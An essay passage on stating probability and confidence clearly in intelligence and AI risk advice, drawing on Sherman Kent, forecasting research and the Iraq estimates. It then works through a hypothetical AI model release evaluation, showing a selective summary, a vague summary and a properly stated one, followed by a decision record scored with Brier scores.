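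Suppose two teams each estimate how often a trick gets past a model's filter. One team has succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, and the other in 3 of 10. Both estimate the likelihood at 30%, but the first team should have more confidence in its estimate. If each team then succeeds in 5 of 10 more attempts, the first team's estimate rises to 32% (35 out of 110) and the second team's rises to 40% (8 out of 20).

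When an official has to decide today, the cost-loss rule uses only the likelihood. An official whose threshold for delaying a release is 6% should allow it at 5%, however uncertain the estimate. But if he can wait two weeks and confidence is low, another test could easily move the estimate past 6%, so it may be worth the wait. If confidence is high, waiting for another test would probably waste the two weeks.

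ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may notice only one of them. If a report says "We have low confidence that the model is very unlikely to help an attacker," one reader will notice "very unlikely" and relax, while another will notice "low confidence" and conclude that the model may well help an attacker. Two sentences avoid this: "The model is very unlikely (5 to 20%) to help an attacker. Our confidence in that estimate is low, because only one team has tested it."

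Leaving out the likelihood altogether makes a confidence level ambiguous. The Iraq estimate didn't explain its confidence levels. In a defence of the estimate reproduced by ProCon, an official summarised its main judgements as high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapons. Only the second judgement turned out to be right. A reader could take "moderate confidence" to mean either a 60% chance, or a 90% chance based on patchy evidence.

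### How people read the words

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA office that produced the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

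Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had taken it to mean. Their answers ranged from about 20-80 to 80-20, Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*. They had all approved the same sentence but understood it differently, as members of an AI panel might when they approve "cannot rule out".

Kent and a colleague drew up a table with five grades. "Probable", for example, meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. They also proposed that analysts use "possible" only for something important whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never strengthen it with a word like "serious". Kent nicknamed the colleagues who resisted "poets". The poets thought language could convey only a general sense of likelihood, and that readers who agreed with them would miss a writer's careful distinctions.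 Kent conceded that such readers would miss them, but wrote that he deplored this.

Some expressions of probability are less ambiguous than "serious possibility". In a survey published in 1964, the most common interpretation of "probably" was 75% among intelligence analysts and 70% among policy officials. For "unlikely", it was 20% in both groups. The gap was wider for "highly likely", at 90% for analysts and 80% for officials.

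A table of definitions helps less than Kent hoped. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's climate reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. People's estimates were generally closer to 50% than the scientists intended, even when they could consult the official definitions. Budescu and colleagues (2014) later found the same pattern across 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very likely (above 90%)". An adviser should therefore print the number beside the word. Without it, many readers will probably take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the adviser intended, and "very likely" a lower one.

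### Whether the numbers contain information

Readers learn nothing from a number, however well they understand it, if the expert made it up. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded each forecast to coarser scales, including one like the American directive's seven terms, and checked how much accuracy it lost. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and not only for very high or very low probabilities or for questions about the near future.

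So forecasters who said 65% rather than "likely" were often conveying real information. But they had practised on many questions with clear outcomes and received scores. Someone estimating for the first time whether a model would help terrorists has had no such feedback, so the finding doesn't justify quoting their estimate to the nearest percentage point.

Working analysts can also forecast well. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities matched the outcomes well. When they erred, they mostly claimed too little certainty, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. An adviser who adds extra caveats because a minister will read the paper may therefore make it less accurate. However, someone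 could later check whether these forecasts were right, which isn't true of many judgements about AI.

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), written for RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose forecasting as a supplement to the structured techniques that analysts already use, such as scenarios and red teams. This seems sensible, because a series of scored forecasts eventually shows whether an analyst is usually right, which a matrix of hypotheses doesn't. But their case is based on how well the methods fit together, and someone still has to test whether analysts who combine them do better.

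### False precision and misuse

British analysts express probability in words because a figure such as 55% could look too precise when most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. A range such as "20 to 35%" largely avoids this problem, and readers learn far more from it than from "may". The range has to be narrow, since "5 to 80%" excludes so little that it is still vague.

In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that using numbers to estimate probabilities magnified participants' overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. But when participants read other people's assessments, numbers made them less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. An organisation could reasonably ask for numbers from people who have practised making estimates and had them scored, and treat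 everyone else's numbers more cautiously.

Leaders can also misuse a number by quoting it alone, as Blair did in his foreword to the British dossier. The Joint Intelligence Committee had written that chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. Blair told readers that some of the weapons could be ready within 45 minutes of an order. The figure was specific and easy to remember, which probably helped it spread further than any warning about the quality of the intelligence. A company's "94% blocked" figure could likewise spread further than the news that outsiders have already beaten the filter.

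But avoiding numbers doesn't prevent misuse. In the American paper, officials only had to remove "we assess" to make a judgement look like a fact. Numbers at least make it easier to check a public claim against the original advice. If an adviser writes "20 to 35%" and the minister announces that there is "no evidence of danger", anyone with both texts can see the difference. If the adviser had written that "some uncertainty remains", the minister could claim to have taken it into account.

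On some questions, even a specialist can't defend a range. He can then follow Kent and write that the harm is possible but that he can't estimate the odds, and say what evidence would let him estimate them. That is more honest than an invented 10%. He should do this rarely, though, because a decision-maker who hears that everything is possible still has to act as though some things are more likely than others.

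### One evaluation in three summaries

Suppose a company wants to release a model in March and has tested whether it helps untrained people break into hospital networks. In a trial, 12 of 30 novices with the model broke into a practice network, compared with 7 of 30 who had only the internet. The success rate was 17 percentage points higher with the model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 40 points higher. No staff defended the practice network. The company's filter blocked 188 of 200 harmful requests, but an outside team got past it in nine hours. The testers gave the model only one set of tools.

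Someone who wants to launch the model could write this selective summary:

> The company's filter blocks 94% of harmful requests. In a controlled trial, the model did not significantly increase the success of novice attackers. It is ready for general release.

Both findings are accurate, but the summary still counts as selective use under the criterion, because a reader who learned about the nine hours or the width of the interval might no longer accept the conclusion. A campaigner who wrote that novices with the model succeeded 71% more often and that outsiders beat its safeguards in nine hours would be just as accurate and just as selective.

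A committee that wanted to offend nobody might prefer a vague summary:

> Testing indicated some potential for meaningful uplift in certain cyber tasks, but results were mixed. Safeguards worked well overall but may not stop every determined user. Serious misuse cannot be ruled out.

Nothing in this summary is false, but it is hard to imagine an outcome that would prove it wrong. The chief executive could cite it to defend either launching the model or cancelling it.

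A properly stated summary takes more space:

> If we release the model to everyone in March with its present filter, it is unlikely (20 to 35%) that the model will at least double the rate at which untrained people can break into hospital networks. We have low confidence in this estimate. In the only trial, 12 of 30 people succeeded with the model and 7 of 30 succeeded without it, a difference that chance could explain. Nobody was defending the practice network, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. But we tested the model with only one set of tools, and better ones might make it more useful. The filter blocked 188 of 200 harmful requests, but an outside team got past it in nine hours. The head of security testing disagrees with our estimate and puts the probability at 50 to 60%, because she expects attackers to share any method that beats the filter before we can block it. The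 rest of us expect to block most such methods within a day. We would lower our estimate to below 10% if a trial with 200 people in each group found that the model raised the success rate by less than 5 percentage points. We would adopt her estimate if a second outside team got past the repaired filter in less than a day.

The opening sentence contains the judgement, its probability and the conditions under which it applies, so it can be understood on its own better than the opening of the Iran estimate could. A separate sentence gives the confidence level and the reasons for it. The dissent names an office, gives a number and identifies the disputed assumption, which the company can investigate by timing how quickly it blocks the next few methods. Because both probabilities are stated, nobody had to negotiate a phrase that hides the difference between 25% and 55%.

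A decision-maker who would restrict the model at 30% may still find the summary unsatisfying, because the range includes her limit. She could ask for a single best estimate, or delay the release until the larger trial is finished, provided that the trial costs less than it is likely to save. The cost-loss rule also uses the probability of an actual attack, while the summary covers only how much the model helps attackers. Somebody would still have to estimate how many people would try.

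Someone who wants to misuse the summary can do so however carefully it is worded. A press officer, for example, could quote only the word "unlikely". The adviser can make this harder by sending the same page to everyone involved in the decision, including the head of security testing, and by asking to see any shorter version before it goes out.

### A record of the decision

The company now decides to release the model in March to vetted customers only. The decision record takes up where the page written before the evaluation left off. It states what the company chose, who chose it and which alternatives they rejected, and it has the summary attached, with its dissent. It also has three entries that people often leave out:

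| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Findings that counted against the choice | The trial found no significant gain; the filter blocked 94% of harmful requests; hospitals that don't qualify as vetted customers can't use the model to find their own flaws |
| Date of review | 1 June, or within a week if the larger trial finishes sooner |
| Forecasts to score | By 1 June, a second outside team gets past the repaired filter in less than a day (40%); the larger trial finds a gain of at least 10 points (55%); a competitor releases a similar model without restrictions (70%) |

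This choice is cautious, so the findings that count against it are the reassuring ones. If the company had released the model to everyone, the entry would instead have listed the nine-hour break-in and the upper end of the confidence interval. Recording the findings against a decision makes it harder to claim later that all the evidence pointed one way, and it helps reviewers see which findings have changed.

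A review date would have been useful in 2002. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November, a month after the American estimate, and carried out more than 760 inspections by the end of February. Crail reports that apparently neither the agencies nor the administration reassessed the estimate before the invasion, although the inspectors had found no evidence of active programmes. Butler's panel was surprised that nobody in Britain had formally re-evaluated the intelligence as the inspectors kept finding very little. Recording a review date doesn't guarantee an honest review, but it makes skipping the review a deliberate decision.

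The company can score each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the second team does get past the filter, the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so an adviser whose average stays above that is doing worse than a person who never commits to anything.

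Three forecasts are far too few to judge an adviser, who will sometimes be unlucky. After fifty or a hundred, the company can check whether the things he called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time. It should also judge forecasts separately from the decisions based on them. Suppose the company estimated that a release had a 3% chance of causing serious harm. The release may have been a mistake even if nothing happened, if the expected loss from it exceeded the loss from waiting. A harmful outcome wouldn't by itself show that the estimate was wrong.
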